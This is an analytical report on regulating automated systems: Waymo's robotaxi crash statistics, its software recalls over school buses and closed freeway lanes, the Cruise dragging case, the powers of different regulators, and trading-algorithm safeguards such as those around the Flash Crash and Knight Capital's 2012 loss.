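| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
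| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| **All four** | **50.0 million** | **64** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **68% lower** |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 25 crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, but with numbers this small the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The comparison may also be unfair to Waymo. Its cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, and crashes are generally more common in denser areas.

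Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the reduction from 68% to 67%.

Waymo's crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent than human drivers'. Part of this gap doesn't reflect driving skill, because nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but far too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers around bicycles.

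The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so it is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis improve on today's traffic. But a robotaxi could easily beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

The same work produces no crash rate for other companies. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but without mileage data they couldn't tell whether Cruise was more dangerous than Waymo or than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the patchy data.

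The method is also too slow for a growing industry. The study appeared in July 2026 but covered crashes only up to the end of 2024, and by then Waymo had driven more than 80% of its driverless miles since the study period ended. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, over five times the number of separate incidents that the IIHS researchers sorted from a period of three and a half years. Nearly all the descriptions they read had redactions, and some were blank. IIHS president David Harkey concludes in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

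NHTSA's own staff have reviewed a larger set of crashes, 1,493 up to June 2025. They sorted the crashes by type but made no claims about safety (Espeland, 2026).

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. It puts the reduction in crashes with any injury at 82%.

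Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method comes from peer-reviewed research, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). That study covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections, where injury-causing crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark.

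The agreement with IIHS on injuries is reassuring because the two used different methods. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive and adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report, so it gets a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. Waymo also counts more of its own injury crashes, because the IIHS researchers left out incidents that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Waymo's rate is 0.67 on its own count and 0.28 on theirs, so the two differences almost cancel out when its cars are compared with human drivers.

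They don't cancel out in San Francisco, where Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for location is reasonable in principle, but the San Francisco result depends so heavily on that adjustment that it deserves more caution than the overall result.

The count of 3 serious-injury crashes may be too low, because Waymo confirms the severity of an injury from police reports and lists the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Even if the true number were 9, the reduction would still be about 84%.

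The IIHS analysis was independent, but it relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Both comparisons use human crash rates for surface streets only, so neither shows how safe the cars are on freeways.

### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Serious injuries are common enough for 271 million miles to show a clear difference, but deaths are much rarer. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile and drives *n* miles, the chance of no deaths is *e*^(−*rn*), assuming deaths occur independently. This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3/*n*.

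Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The average US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000 miles

One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

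There were no fatal crashes in the IIHS data, but human drivers in the same cities would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none.

At least two people have since died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September of that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. Neither Waymo seems to have caused the crash, but both crashes count because the comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, for Waymo and human drivers alike. Waymo's figures imply that two of its roughly three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, so those three presumably include both fatal crashes.

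At the human rate in the IIHS data, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Two is a good result, but a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. So Waymo may well prevent deaths, but there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it does. If there have been fatal crashes besides these two, the evidence is even weaker.

Software updates make the problem worse. The calculation assumes that the same driver covers every mile, but an update can change how the whole fleet drives overnight. Waymo drove about 215 million miles between February 2025 and June 2026, or 12.6 million a month. If it made a major change every month, then even a version with no deaths would have an upper limit on its death rate of about 24 per 100 million miles, over twenty times the US average.

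Miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence, because most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged. But someone has to show this for each new version. Waymo says it evaluates every version before release, sets out the evidence for its process in a safety case, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. Outside researchers might struggle to repeat that check for a particular version, because NHTSA lets companies ask to keep the version name in a crash report confidential.

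### What a good average can hide

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate even if all its cars share a serious fault. A fleet that drove 100 million miles at Waymo's overall rate in the IIHS study would have 128 crashes, compared with 406 for human drivers. Suppose an update made every car ten times as likely as a person to crash in one particular situation, which accounts for one mile in a thousand. The fleet would have about 4 crashes in that situation, compared with about 0.4 for human drivers. Its total would rise to 132, which is 67% below the human figure instead of 68%.

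Nobody would notice this in the average, but people who often encountered that situation would be in much more danger. If the situation involved children getting off a school bus, those four crashes could also be much worse than most of the other 128. A rarer fault might not have caused any crashes yet, even though every car in the fleet had it.

NHTSA is planning rules that would address such faults more directly. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Transport Topics' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* reports that the plan follows incidents in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency responders. A test could expose a fault before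 it injures anyone, as long as its designers think to include the situation that triggers the fault.

The statistics also give little information about individual collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened an investigation. Under the General Order, Waymo had to report the collision within five days because the car hit a pedestrian. In the company's statistics, the collision counts as a crash with an injury, but not a serious injury.

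Investigators can't tell from those numbers whether the car was going too fast for a street where a child might run out, or whether every other Waymo would have driven the same way. To find out, they have to study the car's data and reconstruct the collision. If the car did make a mistake, it would be serious even though the injuries were minor, because the same mistake could kill a child at a slightly higher speed.

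### Did oversight make the cars safer?

The crash studies compare Waymo with human drivers. Measuring the effect of oversight would require comparing Waymo with itself under weaker rules, which neither study does. The company might drive almost as carefully without any regulator, because a single crash can be disastrous for business. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber and Cruise each shut down their driverless programmes after one notorious crash, although regulators also contributed to Cruise's shutdown.

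Comparing states is only a rough test of whether regulation makes driverless cars safer. California regulates them more strictly than Arizona, but Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers was much larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco. The cities differ in their streets, traffic and crash data, so this doesn't show that strict rules make cars more dangerous. California's rules may also protect people in Phoenix, because if Waymo uses much the same software in both places, a correction it makes to satisfy California will reach Phoenix too.

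Waymo publishes its mileage and has a good record. A company with a bad record would have less reason to publish, so Waymo's results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

Better evidence would be crash rates from before and after a regulator limited a fleet or required a repair, along with mileage for each software version. Such data are unlikely to be available soon. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But the General Order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to argue for mileage reporting.

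## Do recalls and permits stop a fleet that repeats a mistake?

Waymo's good average hid faults shared across its fleet. In 2025 its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped for children, and in 2026 they repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo recalled its software both times, but its cars made the same kind of mistake again after each repair. A regulator barred them from freeways in California seven months after the first known entry into a closed lane.

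A recall puts a safety defect on the public record and commits the manufacturer to a remedy, but it does not in itself take a driverless car off the road. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a defect even if it has already fixed it. Waymo had updated all 1,212 of the vehicles it recalled in 2025 for sometimes hitting chains and gates months before the recall, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Until a defect is fixed, the company mostly decides whether the cars keep driving, unless a state restricts its permit.

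### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

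On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS San Francisco that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo gave him three free rides.

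Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. It decided on a recall on 8 June and filed it on 17 June, covering all 3,871 of its systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had already entered a zone, so it presumably expected that some cars would still enter one. It installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

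The next eight known entries into closed lanes came between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

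California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV cited the construction zones and a car that had apparently tried to get around the highway patrol during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

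The order became public only on 17 November, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. By then Waymo had decided to stop freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California had no power over those three cities, so cars with the same fault could legally have kept driving on freeways there.

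On 19 November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with its newer, sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth-generation one from June. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries. It was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Only three of the 11 entries seem to have been public before that filing. The DMV mentioned those three, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, when it explained its order. The date of that incident is uncertain. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives 5 November, while KQED's account fits the three entries that Waymo reported for 9 November. The public apparently learned of the other eight from the recall. NHTSA's General Order covers crashes, so a car that drives through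 a work zone without hitting anything doesn't have to appear in the federal crash data.

Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of November. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it was testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The California restriction remains until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

NHTSA had already accepted a similar arrangement in the spring, after a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo filed that recall without a final remedy and, as a stopgap, updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather. NHTSA replied with a letter requiring an amended report that described the remedy. A stopgap can work well if it keeps cars away from the danger, as a complete freeway ban does, but the 6 November change only reduced how often cars encountered it.

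### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. From September 2025, some Waymos stopped for school buses but drove on too early.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. This explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also comes from Waymo. The priority-vehicle feature predated the fault, so a team that tested only the new prediction method might easily have missed the problem.

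Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, three days before the first related citation. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. On 2 December, it decided to formally recall 3,067 systems. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

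School districts also kept their own records. Austin's district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's recorded six. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. On 24 November, NHTSA's Tanya Topka emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to, but the email did not require it to stop (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

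Nearly a year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet determined why, but the repair may not have fixed the original fault, or the cars may have had a second fault with the same result.

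Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in the autumn of 2025 came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, 20 weeks of school would have produced about 34. Receiving none suggests a real improvement, provided that police and schools were watching as closely as before.

But a violation without a witness or a camera doesn't lead to a citation. In 2025, NHTSA thought other, unreported incidents were very likely because Waymo was driving 2 million miles a week, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Even if the problem ended in March, children had been exposed to it for several months after Waymo declared the repair complete.

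### When a company leaves something out

Waymo's filings at least give regulators a fairly detailed account of what went wrong. In October 2023, Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, did not.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

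Cruise staff met officials the next day and didn't mention the dragging, though they knew about it. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it found out about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the end.

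The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. The financial penalties came much later and were small, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. By comparison, General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

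The permit gave the DMV far more leverage than any of these fines gave the other agencies. But the DMV could use that leverage only because somebody else had the rest of the video. If every agency had seen the same shortened version, the car's most dangerous action, and a fault it shared with hundreds of other cars, might have stayed hidden for much longer. A right to the car's complete recording after any serious crash would have been a better safeguard than relying on the company's presentation.

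### Who can stop a fleet, and when

| Authority | Before launch | After a fault appears | Before the cars return |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Cannot refuse a car that its manufacturer certifies as meeting federal standards | Can investigate, and order a recall after hearing the manufacturer | The company decides that its remedy works, and NHTSA may question this later |
| California DMV | Can refuse a permit for testing or deployment | Can restrict or suspend the permit within days | The company has to satisfy the DMV |
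| British government, under the 2024 Act | Can refuse authorisation | Can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation | The company has to meet the terms of its authorisation |

Under the federal system, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla's Cybercab will test how well that works for a new robotaxi. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. One day of service produces hardly any crash data, so either something went wrong almost at once, or NHTSA had doubts before the launch but no approval decision in which to act on them. An early inquiry could still do a lot of good if it leads to changes while the fleet is small. If it takes a year, Tesla could have many more cars on the road by then, all with the same software.

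California widened its powers in April 2026. Police can now cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and a company whose cars disobey may have its permit restricted or suspended. None of the other authorities has a faster way to stop a group of cars, but this power is meant for emergencies, which planned lane closures usually aren't. The same rules allow tests of heavy driverless trucks on California's roads, ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports, so the DMV will soon have to supervise vehicles that could do much more damage in a construction zone.

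The freeway order was also much narrower than the Cruise suspension. Waymo lost its fastest routes but kept more than 1,000 cars running in Los Angeles alone. A regulator can impose a limited measure like this on weaker evidence, because a mistaken order does less harm to the company and its passengers. It works best when the danger is limited to particular places. School buses go down almost every residential street, so a comparable measure would have to keep the cars off the road at certain hours, as the Austin schools requested.

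Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be authorised before it can legally drive itself. The government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The authorities could therefore count violations involving closed lanes and school buses against a company even if nobody had been hurt. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver in the American crash comparisons. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime for a company under the Act, so a case like Cruise's in Britain could lead to prosecution under a law written for the purpose.

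There is no record yet of how well the British system works. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026. Prior authorisation would have done little about the school-bus fault unless it covered updates, because a new release introduced the fault into cars that were already carrying passengers.

The same problem affects NHTSA's plan to test driving behaviour, which would bring the United States closer to examining cars before launch. Manufacturers would presumably certify their own results, as they do for other federal standards. A test with cones across a lane might have caught a car that couldn't recognise a construction zone. It would be less likely to catch one that recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding something else, unless the test included another hazard at the same moment.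 In a simple school-bus test, the faulty Waymos would have stopped correctly. To catch the fault, examiners would have had to keep the bus there long enough for the car to start moving again, and repeat the test for every software release.

### How well the correction loop worked

Waymo detected problems fairly well. It found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, and the freeway filings show that its safety committee met within a day of each cluster in the spring. Outside records still mattered because the schools documented more violations than the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault.

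Reporting was much weaker for events without a crash. A monthly count of closed-lane entries and illegal bus passes, sent to NHTSA, would have shown the relapse in October instead of late November. Near misses are hard to define, which was NHTSA's problem with collecting them. These events would be easier to define because whether a car entered a closed lane is a yes-or-no question.

Waymo diagnosed some faults better than others. It could trace the school bus fault to a particular software release and explain how it occurred. For the freeway entries in May, it said that the software had given the wrong priority to other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, and the space for the cause on the recall form is blank. If Waymo can't tell which of these faults was responsible, it will find it hard to know whether it has fixed the problem.

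The June update reached every car within two weeks, which is impossible for a recall that needs thousands of owners to visit a garage. But more cars entered closed lanes after each of the changes Waymo made in April, in June and on 6 November. Waymo had validated the school-bus update before installing it, but as with the closed lanes, checking the fix was the weakest step.

One could reasonably count all this as a success. Waymo describes the recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It went further than California required by stopping freeway rides in every state. The second recall of 19 November covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police directing traffic. It followed a collision, and Waymo had finished updating the fleet nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. Even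 with these faults, Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, so keeping the whole fleet off the road for months might have led to more injuries. The freeway pause avoided that risk by stopping only the dangerous part of the service.

Nobody was hurt in the 11 autumn entries, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if one entry in ten ended in a collision, there would be about a 31% chance of 11 entries without one, assuming each was independent of the others. Construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, and three cars that follow each other into the same closed lane could hit the same crew. The DMV was right not to wait for an injury, but it would have been better if someone outside the company had also checked the June repair before the cars went back.

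Such a check doesn't have to take long. By the same calculation used for miles without a death, test cars would need to pass about 3,000 closed lanes in a row without entering one to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. A hundred cars that each met three closures a night could do this in ten nights, with a specialist at the wheel to brake if the software made a mistake.

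## Can trading rules contain an algorithm that runs out of control?

In August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Waymo, by contrast, usually had days or weeks between groups of closed-lane incidents. A trading program can do most of its damage before anyone understands the fault, so the rules for automated trading rely heavily on limits that take effect without anyone having to diagnose it.

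Such limits can keep the loss small, but only if firms set them at sensible levels and connect them to the systems that send orders. Knight hadn't connected its limits, and ten years later Citigroup's London business lacked one of the most important ones.

### Limits at the firm and limits in the market

The first check takes place before an order leaves the firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It makes brokers, who control access to the stock exchanges, responsible for the orders they send there. A broker's systems must reject orders with an implausible price or size, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

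The capital limit is especially useful because it applies to the program's total position. Suppose a program may build up a position of at most $50 million, and a fault makes it buy $10,000 of shares repeatedly. Each order is small enough to pass the size check, but the 5,001st would breach the capital limit, so the system rejects it even if nobody has noticed the fault.

The European Union's detailed rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends, as well as real-time monitoring with alerts within five seconds of a problem. They also require a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. A firm that uses it late still owns whatever the program has bought. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't explicitly require a kill function,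 but a broker that can't cut off a faulty program will find it hard to comply.

The market runs the other two controls, which apply no matter who caused the problem. Limit Up-Limit Down stops an American share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* gives bands that start at 5% and depend partly on the share's price. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

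The band catches sudden falls but not steady ones, because the average moves with the price. A share that lost 1% of its value every minute would stay within a 5% band but be down 45% after an hour.

The last control halts trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers a second halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

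### The Flash Crash of 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 led to the present form of both market controls. That afternoon, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a large fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period,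 the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. But many individual shares kept falling, because the firms that normally quote prices for them had paused their systems or withdrawn. The SEC staff study *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports that in the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

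The selling algorithm followed its instructions, and the fund company wanted to sell $4.1 billion of futures, so a limit inside the company might have let the whole order through. The importance of the sale is also disputed. American authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The five-second pause didn't depend on knowing whether the sale or Sarao contributed more to the crash.

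After the crash, exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, starting in June 2010. These pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set one off. Limit Up-Limit Down, which began to replace them in April 2013, is meant to prevent such trades. The SEC also approved lower thresholds for market-wide halts, which had previously required falls of 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow Jones index. The old thresholds didn't stop trading on 6 May, but today's first threshold would have, because the S&P 500 was down by as much as 8.6% that afternoon.

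The market access rule came out of the same year but not out of the crash, since the SEC had proposed it in January.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012 at Knight, a firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

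One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wanted to update it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code was supposed to replace an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code also reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold, so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which left it with no working way to stop.

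In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

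Once the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff could see a large position building in one account, but that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new one came from. Knight's technology team tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

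By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $10.2 million a minute:

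$460 million ÷ 45 minutes × 5 minutes ≈ $51 million

Stopping the orders after five minutes would therefore have left Knight with a loss of about $51 million. This estimate is rough because the orders didn't arrive at a constant rate and the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

An automatic limit could have done far better than a person who took five minutes to react. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in less than a second at that pace, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Even a $100 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds, and the loss would have been around $7 million if it had stayed in proportion to the positions.

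Rule 15c3-5 already required automatic limits of this kind. Its first requirements took effect in July 2011, more than a year before the accident, and the SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule throughout that time. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the order-splitting program malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other programs could send mistaken orders.

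The chief executive's annual certificate didn't help either. Because of a drafting error, it said that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. He signed it without noticing, but a correctly worded certificate would presumably have been just as mistaken. This is a weakness of self-certification in general. It would have been more informative to send the system an order that breached the firm's capital limit and see whether it got through.

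Knight paid a $12 million fine in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such a loss, so the threat of a larger fine would probably have made little difference.

Knight bore most but not all of the damage. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors trading those stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The trading pauses for individual stocks that existed by then could at most have limited those price moves, and they were never meant to stop a firm from ruining itself.

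### The halts of 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply as the market opened. It paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. These products averaged more than three pauses each.

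A fund's price should stay close to the value of what it owns, but that value is hard to judge when some of its shares aren't trading. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also fell steeply, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses followed a surge in trading while the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew.

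The bands also hindered the recovery. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. A rule that treats rises and falls alike will stop people from quickly correcting a bad price.

The market-wide halt had the opposite problem and never took effect. The biggest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% below its previous close, and the shares it held fell 8% based on actual trading prices. The official index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) gives the likely reason. The index used prices from each share's home exchange, so it still used Friday's closing price for shares that hadn't yet opened in New York.

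The rule was supposed to halt trading after a fall of that size, but it didn't because the index was out of date. A halt might not have helped, since the fund had already climbed back above its opening price by 9:40 a.m. Fifteen minutes without trading could have left investors stuck near the bottom.

Exchanges changed Limit Up-Limit Down in July 2016, after their analysis showed that most halts involved securities with no trade in the opening auction. For these securities, the system used the midpoint of the opening quotes as the starting price. According to the SEC, the exchanges believed that this price was often skewed.

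### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

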